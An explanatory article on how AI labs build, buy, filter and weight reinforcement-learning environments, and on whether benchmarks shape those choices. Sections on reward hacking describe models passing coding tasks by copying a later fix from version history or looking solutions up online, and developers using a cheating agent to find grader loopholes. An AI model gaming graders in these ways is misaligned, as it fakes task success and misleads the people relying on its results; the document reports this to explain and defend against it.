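# How AI labs choose reinforcement-learning environments, and how benchmarks influence the choice

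## Why reinforcement learning forces a choice of training tasks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer collects a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The next token in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to grade the model's predictions. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluent language, but little practice at completing whole tasks. The model gets that practice in the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer sets it problems, scores its attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also run shorter stages between these two, such as midtraining, which uses a smaller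 and more selective body of text.

Developers first used RL on language models to make chatbots more helpful, training them on human preferences. The current method, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, relies on automatic checks instead. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field each year, dates its start to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and says it spread to nearly every other major lab during 2025. Sebastian Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer right or wrong, which is easiest in mathematics and code.

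### One bug, one test suite

Suppose a software library for handling dates has a bug that gives the wrong day of the week for 29 February. An engineer at an AI lab takes the library's code repository as it stood just before its programmers fixed the bug, along with its test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. One test fails because of the bug.

The *RL environment* is the setting in which the model acts, here a copy of the repository on an isolated machine, with a terminal for reading files, editing them and running commands. A *task* is one assignment in that environment. It consists of a prompt, here an instruction to find and repair the fault, and a *grader*, which scores the attempt. This grader runs the test suite and accepts the repair if the failing test now passes and the other tests still do. Where no such test exists, the grader may be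 another language model that marks the work against a rubric. Chris Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give much the same example. They also warn that some people in the industry call a single container with one task an environment, while others mean a whole collection.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the basic procedure in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought, produces a solution, and only then receives a score, which becomes the training signal for every action along the way. Labs usually run many rollouts of the same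 task. If the model tries the date bug eight times and the grader accepts two attempts, the *pass rate* is 25%. The training algorithm can then compare the two successes with the six failures and shift the model towards whatever the successes had in common.

The date bug would be one of a great many tasks. A lab's *training mix* is the full set of environments and tasks it trains on, and the share each one gets. For example, the mix includes how much of the training is bug fixing, how much is mathematics and how much is spreadsheet work. Labs build some of these environments themselves and buy others from specialist suppliers.

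A *benchmark*, or eval, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outsiders use to compare models. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in public software projects, and the projects' own tests check the result. Like the training environment for the date bug, it has a repository, a prompt and a grader. Developers train the model on the environment but are supposed to use the benchmark only for measurement. The same task can serve either purpose, and Barber and Denain report that some customers ask environment companies for both benchmarks and training material.

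### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever was puzzled that the models of 2025 did very well on evals he considered hard, while their economic effect seemed to him to lag far behind. They also failed in ways that were surprising given their scores. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second one, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the cycle can repeat.

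He had two possible explanations. The one he called "more whimsical" was that RL makes models too single-minded and narrowly focused, and so unaware of some basic things even as it makes them more aware of others. He spent more time on the second, which concerns the people who choose the training data.

In pretraining, Sutskever argued, nobody had to decide what to train on, "because that answer was everything". In RL, a team has to decide which kinds of training to give the model and for what purposes, and the number of environments it could build is enormous. The team wants the model to look good on release day, so it uses the evals as a guide and asks what RL training would help the model do well on them. Sutskever thinks that people do this "inadvertently". His account requires only that they want to do well on a public measure, not that they intend to cheat. He also claimed that models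 generalize dramatically worse than people do. Together, the two claims could explain why a model does better on evals than in use.

The argument needs both claims. If training on eval-like tasks also improved models at other work, a lab that took its environments from the evals would still get a model as good in use as on the tests. If models generalized badly but labs chose environments without regard to evals, there would be no particular reason for models to do better on evals than on other work. Together, the two claims predict a gap in the direction Sutskever described, and evidence against either would weaken the explanation.

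Sutskever illustrated the point about generalization with two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve algorithmic puzzles under time limits. One student wants to be the best, so he practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other finds the subject appealing, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which student would have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student but are even more extreme, because developers collect every competitive programming problem and then generate variations. After so much practice on one kind of problem, it is unsurprising if a model's skill does not carry over to other tasks.

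The comparison makes the conclusion intuitive but doesn't prove it. It is persuasive partly because a student who does very well after 100 hours probably had more talent to begin with, and Sutskever himself credits that student with an "it" factor. Patel also suggested that pretraining might itself amount to 10,000 hours of practice, because the material is already somewhere in the text. In that case pretraining might generalize no better than RL and merely cover more material. Sutskever replied that the main strengths of pretraining are that it uses so much data and that nobody has to think hard about what to include, but he conceded that it is very difficult to reason about how a model relies on that data. The exchange did not settle whether the problem is narrow practice or weak learning from any kind of practice. Patel pointed out that the answer matters for the remedy, since a lab could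 either keep widening its range of environments or look for a training method that lets models learn more from each one.

Sutskever offered this as a hypothesis, based partly on hearsay. He prefaced his claim that all the companies have teams producing new environments with "From what I hear", and he said only that he thinks people take inspiration from evals. He had left OpenAI in 2024. Barber and Denain's interviews support the claim about teams. They found in-house groups building environments at model developers, and they also cite job postings by xAI and Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder who has since left, made a similar claim about the influence of evals a few weeks after Sutskever. His *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, describes lab teams as "inevitably" constructing environments adjacent to benchmarks. Agreement between two well-placed people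 is some evidence, but neither produced a document or a measurement from inside a lab.

### Pretraining involved choices too

Developers also select their pretraining data, so the contrast with reinforcement learning is not absolute. The clearest records of this selection come from developers who publish their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number. Academic papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion.

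Benchmarks helped set the proportions of that mix. The team trained many small models, each on a different mix of sources and topics, and tested them on a suite of benchmark tasks. It then fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the mix, and used it to find the mix with the best predicted average. This procedure sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software among the web pages. When the team switched to a suite that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced a mix that favoured that ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) notes that Google and Meta also chose the pretraining mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive experiments scored on benchmarks.

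Some developers make fewer choices about their training data. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully auditable training run, weighted each source in proportion to its size on disk, so that training used up all sources at the same rate. But roughly 80% of the mix was web data that the datasets' publishers had already filtered for quality, so the mix still depended on other people's choices.

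There is some evidence for Sutskever's "everything" as advice, even if it doesn't describe what labs have done. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) notes that one heavily filtered public dataset keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, and asks whether such filtering is necessary when computing power is plentiful. The researchers trained models of various sizes on a sample of about 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more, after enough training, predicted text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. By extrapolation, training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens might beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, far more than any lab has disclosed using for a training run. That estimate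 extends far beyond the small experiments it is based on, and they mainly measured text prediction rather than success at tasks.

The difference between pretraining and RL is one of degree, though still a large one. A pretraining team mostly selects among texts that people wrote for their own reasons, while an RL task exists only because someone chose to write or adapt a prompt and a grader. Training on tasks also affects benchmark scores more. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer pairs and similar data out of the main pretraining stage, partly because there was too little of it and partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results, which would have obscured their comparisons of other sources. If benchmarks could already influence the mix of web pages used in pretraining, they can influence the choice of RL tasks more, because those tasks resemble test questions.

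### Benchmark-adjacent training, contamination and reward hacking

A benchmark score can mislead for several reasons, which people often confuse. Sutskever's argument concerns *benchmark-adjacent* training, in which the environments resemble a benchmark's tasks without containing them. A lab that wants a better score on SWE-bench Verified might collect thousands of bugs from other repositories, including the date bug, and set them up in the same form.

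The Olmo 3 project documents an example from midtraining rather than RL. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, includes 7,500 training problems that are separate from its test problems. Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems with solutions for each training problem, and they state openly that they did so to raise the MATH score. In a short trial run on an equal mix of this material and web text, the MATH score rose by 13.2 points. The score also rose by 13.9 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems that had not served as the template, so the training helped beyond its immediate target, at least within mathematics.

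Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a broader term, "training on the test task", for any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training, and they stress that it is not malpractice. A lab that wants its model to repair software has good reason to train it on that task. But they worry about comparisons between models, because a difference in scores can reflect how much each model practised the task more than which one is better in general.

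*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in the training data. If the date bug were an item in SWE-bench Verified and the training data included the bug report and its published fix, the model could pass by recalling the fix. Contamination can be accidental, because benchmark items circulate on the web and pretraining data includes a lot of web text. It is hard to distinguish from benchmark-adjacent training when a training task paraphrases a test item. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that a check for matching strings can miss a paraphrase, and that test content can also enter through datasets derived from a benchmark.

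More careful contamination checks also look for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check is designed to catch reuse and close paraphrase. It is unlikely to flag a different bug in a different repository, even if the task closely follows the benchmark's format, so a clean result does not rule out training on tasks that resemble the benchmark.

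*Reward hacking* is behaviour during an attempt that earns the model a high grade without doing what the task intended. For example, a repository's version history may still contain the later change that fixed the date bug. A model that finds this change and copies it will pass every test without diagnosing the bug. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed gave this example and another, in which the model looks up the solution online. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) filtered its midtraining data for both kinds of leak, so that the model would not learn from attempts that had succeeded in these ways.

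Reward hacking is a separate problem from training on tasks that resemble benchmarks. A model can reward hack on a task unlike any benchmark, and it can train on thousands of near-copies of benchmark tasks and solve them all without cheating. Patel joked to Sutskever that the real reward hacking is done by researchers who focus too much on evals. Benchmark scores do guide a lab's choices roughly as grades guide a model's training, but while a better grader can stop a model from copying an old fix, it doesn't change which bugs the lab chose to train on.

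## Who builds and buys environments, and what gets built

A lab that wants thousands of tasks like the date bug can write them itself, commission them from a supplier, or buy a ready-made set that its rivals may also be using. Much of the public information about this trade comes from people who sell in it. For their January 2026 account, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine of them in writing, including staff of environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs", the industry's word for newer and smaller model developers. They don't name the people they quote, and several of their figures come from only one or two interviewees. The figures are a fair guide to what insiders regard as normal, but they aren't a survey of the market.

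### The suppliers

Specialist start-ups are the newest suppliers. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of them in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Almost all were very young, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a website such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise on the copy. Others imitate workplace software such as Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, and a firm called Mechanize concentrates on software engineering tasks. Because each start-up has so few customers, the labs' priorities presumably shape what it builds, even when the labs write none of the tasks.

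Data-labelling firms have moved into the same business. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly hand-labelled data. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, a head of product at Scale AI, said that more than half of his firm's training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier. The two groups of suppliers have also begun to merge. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

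Companies that make workplace software know its interface and quirks better than anyone who copies it. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think the software companies probably help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the details. Other companies restrict access to their products. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. According to Kourabi and Patel, Google has made products such as Gmail harder to scrape, which makes them harder to replicate. The software a model can practice on therefore depends partly on what suppliers have permission to use or are able to imitate.

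The labs' own teams have been taking on more of the work. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Barber and Denain heard three reasons for this: a lab avoids paying a supplier's margin, it keeps its training priorities secret, and its own staff are the experts in some fields, above all AI research. Scale AI was once one of the labs' largest data contractors, but after Meta absorbed most of it, several other labs largely stopped using it for the sake of secrecy. Kourabi and Patel explain that these labs didn't want Meta to learn which data they wanted most. A competitor that knew what a lab was ordering could work out which abilities it was trying to improve.

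A developer with a popular product may be able to train its model in that product instead of a replica. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, which runs an open hub for sharing environments, gave the example of the code editor Cursor. Its developers trained their Composer 1 model inside Cursor, with the tools the model would have when customers used it.

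### Prices

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. Buyers also pay for the environment around the task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. However, one copied application might support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each. Coding environments more often hold a single task, but restoring an old version of a repository is fairly cheap.

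Two founders independently estimated that environments cost about four or five times as much with exclusive rights. Without those rights, a lab's competitors may train on the same material. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 per task in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He described two ways to set a price. The first adds a margin to the firm's costs, so a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour is priced at $1,500 plus the margin. The second starts from the customer's aim, which Foody described as being "at the frontier on a given leaderboard". Mercor estimates how much reaching that position is worth to the customer and how many tasks it would take, then works out a price per task. This is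 direct testimony, from someone who negotiates these purchases, that benchmark rankings can factor into them. Foody didn't say how many customers buy this way, and the example he went on to give was Nvidia, which isn't one of the leading model developers.

Mechanize estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing power on each task during RL training, more than most tasks cost to buy. If that is right, a lab that buys a cheap task with a faulty grader loses money, because the wasted computing power is worth more than the saving. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds whenever computing costs are high relative to the price of tasks.

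### Total spending

The best-known figure for the whole market is $1 billion. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on RL environments over the following year. The report was about a plan and doesn't show what Anthropic went on to spend.

Newer figures are larger but harder to interpret. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese write-up of a podcast that SemiAnalysis recorded in July 2026, puts the labs' combined budgets for the year at more than $10 billion. It describes this as spending on data in one place and on RL environment data in another. The difference matters because data budgets also cover work such as rating answers and writing examples. The article also says that labs will pay more than $10,000 for a top coding task, which fits the upper end of the earlier estimates but gives little indication of the typical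 price.

Suppliers' revenues give a partial check on what labs spend. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That total covers all of Mercor's work, not only environments. Foody has since claimed revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, but *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (Outlook Business) cites a Bloomberg report that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. Most of the labs' money therefore pays for experts' time. Among the specialists, Fleet, which sells copies of applications, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information.

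Foody said that some frontier labs "might buy" 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, the price he gave for a legal task, such an order would cost $100 million a month, which is about Mercor's average total monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. Either orders of that size are exceptional or the tasks in them cost much less.

Even the largest of these sums is modest next to the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's Epoch AI note, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over a year would be about 2.5% of its annual spending on computing and infrastructure. Money is probably not the main limit on how many tasks a leading lab can use. The founders and researchers who spoke to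 Barber and Denain complained more about quality control. They said it was easier to find experts than to manage them, keep them motivated and make sure they weren't getting a language model to do the work.

### Purchasing at three labs

The most detailed public comparison of how the large labs buy environments is from SemiAnalysis, published in January 2026. Kourabi and Patel, who wrote it, state some claims as fact and introduce others with "we believe" or "we think". The labs have not confirmed any of these claims.

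In their account, Anthropic buys environments aggressively and is often a new environment company's first customer. It offers these companies exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on how to build. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen such companies, and suggest it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. Managing so many contractors takes effort, and they believe Anthropic makes most of them use specified frameworks for the isolated machines that run tasks. Coding remains its main interest, but it has been buying more environments for computer use (operating software through the screen, as a person does) and biology.

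They believe that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers than Anthropic but spends more on data overall, because it is developing many products at once. To train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out errands on the web, OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites. At about $20,000 each, a hundred would have cost $2 million. OpenAI is also hiring its own human experts to reduce its dependence on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. The copied sites are bought once and can be used to train later models, and records of earlier attempts are reused in midtraining. A choice of environments can therefore influence several generations of models, including some whose developers had no part in that choice.

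Google DeepMind's purchasing is decentralised, with researchers on separate teams driving it. They have mostly wanted environments for coding and computer use, especially for machine-learning work. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it does not need to buy imitations of them, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use the originals. Kourabi and Patel expect Google to train Gemini on this behaviour eventually, but see internal politics as an obstacle.

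### Turning GitHub into coding tasks

Coding environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers even acquire defunct start-ups for their private code repositories, which can be turned into new tasks. They illustrate the process with SWE-rebench, a benchmark whose creators automated turning public code into tasks, and expect labs to use similar methods.

Each task starts from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that its maintainers review and may accept. Suppose a volunteer fixed the date bug in a pull request and added a test for 29 February. The pull request then contains nearly everything a task needs: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, a correct fix, and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

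SWE-rebench began with about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories whose licences permit reuse. The first filters kept pull requests that maintainers had merged into the main version of the code, that described the problem in enough detail, and that changed more than one file. Each pull request also had to add or modify tests, because the tests would become the grader.

The next step was to make each old version of the code run, which is tedious for a person. A language model read the project's installation files and wrote a recipe with the right version of Python, the commands that install the software the project depends on, and the command that runs the tests.

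The pipeline then checked each candidate by running it in an isolated container. At least one test had to fail on the code before the volunteer's repair. After the repair, every test that had failed had to pass, and every test that had passed had to keep passing. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

The last check shows that the tests can distinguish the broken code from one correct repair, but not that they would accept every other correct repair or reject every bad one. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that the description doesn't mention, or it might check 29 February 2024 and miss the same fault in 2028. The filters would also exclude changes that make code easier to read without altering what it does, however valuable to the project, because no test would fail before such a change.

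SWE-smith avoids the low yield by planting bugs in working code. A language model installs the latest version of a repository, and SWE-smith then adds bugs in one of four ways. It can have a model write a subtle error into a function, make a mechanical change such as swapping the two branches of an if/else statement, have a model undo a real pull request in the current code, or combine several single-function bugs into a harder task. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test. In the date library, it might swap the branches that handle leap years and ordinary years, and the test for 29 February would fail.

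A lab can plant many bugs in one working installation, including in parts of the code that no recent pull request touched. Mined pull requests are closer to the mistakes programmers actually make. Kourabi and Patel suggest that a lab could apply both methods to the same repositories, and they think this is a good approximation of what frontier labs do. Such pipelines produce tens of thousands of tasks, which at least matches the scale at DeepSeek, which used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

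### A task that needs a lawyer

Most professions have no archive like GitHub, which holds millions of finished jobs, many with a test attached. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody described a legal environment that Mercor had published. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on, and outlined all the emails, messages and files that such a project would produce. Language models helped write the documents, which Mercor loaded into a copy of Google's office software. One task is to compare the maximum liability of an oil tanker company with that of an energy company under a particular statute, and the answer depends on papers scattered through the files.

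The grader is a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. A lawyer writes it, much as a professor might write one for an essay. Before using the rubric, Mercor runs a model on the task about ten times, scores the attempts, and has people and automated systems check that the scores reflect the quality of the work. The rubric has to work even for good answers and mistakes that the lawyer didn't anticipate.

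Foody argues that in most fields only people can write such rubrics. He says a model that can't yet do a job well can't reliably tell where it went wrong, and if half of its criteria were wrong, the scores would be too noisy for training. He has a financial interest in this view because he sells experts' time, but he concedes some exceptions. A mathematical answer can be checked outright, a model that attacks a computer system can test one that defends it, and a strong model can write tasks for a weaker one. Kourabi and Patel see promise in companies that are trying to get models to write rubrics, but report that labs still rely mainly on people.

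### Which domains get built

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records to "explode" for that reason. Coding meets both conditions. According to 许, it brings in more than 70% of frontier labs' API revenue, and test suites make much of it easy to grade. Mathematics is even easier to grade, which helped it come first, and it needs no elaborate environment. But one interviewee thought demand for it might be shrinking, and another observed that practice on it transfers less well to other abilities.

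The cost of each attempt also affects what gets built. A biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days, while a model can make dozens of attempts at a coding task at the same time. Kourabi and Patel describe the cost of 64 attempts at a coding task as trivial, which is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task. Even so, 64 biology experiments at $1,000 each would cost far more, at $64,000.

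Labs weigh these considerations differently. Rane said that the labs had diverged over the previous year, with some concentrating on coding, some on business customers and others perhaps on consumers. Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody wrote that labs want models that do "economically valuable work", and that the clearest view of such work is inside companies. The announcement also advertised Mercor's services to those companies.

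In Sutskever's account, evals are the main influence on these choices. Evidence from suppliers and analysts suggests that revenue is at least a second influence. A lab that cared only about sales would train heavily on bug fixing even if SWE-bench had never existed. Its environments would also look like SWE-bench, because benchmarks and training tasks both need a clear instruction, a starting point that can be restored, and an easy way to score the result. A resemblance between a lab's environments and public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that anyone copied the benchmarks.

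The same requirements exclude much ordinary work. Two repairs to the date library can pass the same tests even if one is far easier to maintain, and a researcher at a neolab told Barber and Denain that graders struggle to reward the better design. Rubrics extend training to this sort of work, but they take more expert time and give a less certain score. Kourabi and Patel report that labs are spending more on photography, music and design, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

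Other work is difficult to simulate. Foody said that developers mostly don't yet train agents on tasks that take longer than ten hours. When he asks people how much of their job involves dealing with others, most answer 60 or 70%. He guesses that roughly 1% of evals measure how well a model does that. An environment for it would need simulated colleagues who misunderstand requests, change their minds and reply late, and a grader that could assess whether the model handled them well.

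## How tasks are filtered and weighted in the training mix

A lab doesn't train equally on all the tasks it has built or bought. It discards many, saves some until the model is better, and decides what share of the training each kind of task gets. Some of these decisions follow from the arithmetic of the training method and have nothing to do with benchmarks. Benchmarks can have more influence on the share each kind of task gets.

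### Why attempts have to differ

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, or a variant of it. The algorithm compares each rollout with the others on the same task, which together form a group, and gives rollout number i an *advantage*:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − m) / s

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward the grader gave the rollout, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary around that average. Training makes the model's choices in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

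In the date-bug example, the model made eight attempts and two succeeded. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so r<sub>i</sub> − m is zero for every rollout. The algorithm then favours no attempt over another, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts the lab paid to run. The same happens if all eight succeed. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator or skip the group.

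Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more influence, so a single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9. Some developers skip this step. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes subtracting the group average without dividing, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 for the date bug. With either method, if every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

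A more detailed grader can sometimes make a group of attempts useful for training even when they all pass. For some coding tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi had an agent study earlier attempts and write a rubric for the task. Xiaomi then multiplied the test result, 1 or 0, by a score for the quality of the code and a score for how the model had gone about the work. A failed repair still received a reward of zero, but eight repairs that all passed the tests could now receive different rewards.

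### The usual range of pass rates

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With a pass rate of 2% and 64 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>64</sup>, or about 73%. The other 27% of 64-attempt groups would contain no successes and give the lab no signal. At a pass rate of 1%, that share rises to about 53%.

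Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Labs that make fewer attempts per task need a higher minimum. Xiaomi used 16 attempts, as did Nvidia for its open Nemotron 3 models. A task with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of producing at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 28% chance in 16. With 16 attempts, the pass rate would have to be about 8% to give the same 73% chance.

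A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be very hard or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task is acceptable only if another person has solved it without seeing the answer. But labs have a reason to keep some unsolved tasks, since the model may learn to solve them after practising on easier ones. An interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. *LegoEnv* (2026), which describes a method for assembling environments from reusable parts, took a similar approach. Its 1,516 training environments included those that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, and 220 that the teacher had never solved.

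Barber and Denain report a suggestion that a lab might discard a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. Such a task is still useful for training. At a 70% pass rate, 16 attempts all succeed only 0.3% of the time, so nearly every group of attempts still gives a training signal. The reason to drop the task is that the same computing power could go to one the model has more to learn from. A lab with few good tasks might reasonably keep it longer.

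Further training can also stop helping before the training reward stops rising. In the *LegoEnv* experiment, the model's evaluation pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and then stayed in that range, while the training reward kept rising. The researchers concluded that the model was still fitting the training environments after it had learned whatever carried over to the evaluation. The gain in pass rate was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much carried over.

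### Filtering tasks before training

Developers usually estimate pass rates by having a model attempt the tasks before training starts. How much they discard varies widely. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on a model named ROME, started from about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty, judged by the pass rates of several open models and an early version of ROME. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a large-scale project that turns public code into environments, removed tasks that its base model found too easy or too hard. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia removed only the tasks that the model solved on every attempt after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates worked examples.

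An average pass rate for a whole collection is much less informative than a pass rate for each task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a check on 50 tasks from a synthetic collection. DeepSeek's own experimental model solved 12% of them, and the best closed model solved 62%. The tasks were clearly hard, and most were probably possible. But DeepSeek's model could have reached 12% by always solving the same six tasks and never solving the other 44, in which case none of the tasks would have given it a training signal.

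These filters select tasks by difficulty, regardless of whether a task resembles a benchmark, so they don't correct a pool that is already skewed towards one. If most of the tasks a lab collected resemble SWE-bench, most of those that pass the filter probably will too.

### Checking the grader

A pass rate depends on the grader as well as the model. A task with a broken test can look impossible, and a task the model cheats on a third of the time can look ideally difficult. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and developers now check for reward hacking separately.

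Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent then read the problem, the tests, the reference solution and the full record of every attempt. It worked out what a correct solution required, judged the attempts for itself, and compared its judgements with the test results. The tests might be missing something if it thought a passing attempt was wrong, or be too strict if it thought a failing attempt was right. Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times on each task that had a reference solution, to catch tests that gave different results on identical code.

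Next, an agent instructed to cheat looked for ways to pass without doing the work, such as finding a copy of the solution in a cache. It found many routes that the engineers had not seen during training. They closed these and repeated the process until the agent found none. During training, a grader set the reward for any confirmed cheating to zero. The confirmed share stayed below 2% throughout, though this excludes any cheating the grader missed.

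*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar process, in which several agents attempt a task and an independent agent inspects the environment and their work for errors and opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek keeps monitoring tasks as it reuses them in new training runs. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with 14,399 environments for command-line work. GPT-5.4 first checked each one against a rubric, and a capable agent then had to solve it within a set budget. About 3,500 environments passed both checks.

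### Following the model's progress

A filter goes out of date as the model improves, so some developers change the difficulty of the tasks during training. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia chose the tasks in each batch so that their pass rates formed a bell curve around a target. It steadily lowered the target to move from easy tasks to hard ones. When progress levelled off, Nvidia measured the pass rates again with its best version of the model so far and drew up a new schedule. In Nvidia's comparison with random sampling, which kept the proportions of the domains the same, random sampling biased the model towards easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones well.

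Nvidia's developers set the speed of their schedule in advance. In *TRON* (2026), a set of 520 environments for visual reasoning, the speed depends on the model's performance. Each environment generates puzzles at several levels of difficulty and moves up a level when average accuracy over the last 32 attempts reaches 80%.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) adjusts the environments themselves. In one household simulation, the model has to put a clean mug on a desk. The software can hide the mug in a drawer to make the task harder, or wash it in advance to make it easier. An automated system analyzes the model's failures, proposes a change and tests it with new attempts, while the original grader stays in place. In RL experiments, the changed environments improved results by up to 6.5 points. The training and test tasks were separate but came from the same benchmarks, so the gains don't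 show how much the method helps with other kinds of work.

### Setting the shares

The simplest way to divide up training is to fix the proportion of each type of task. Xiaomi's RL tasks were 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following information in a long context. If every batch of 1,568 tasks had the same proportions, each contained about 1,066 coding tasks and 47 long-context tasks.

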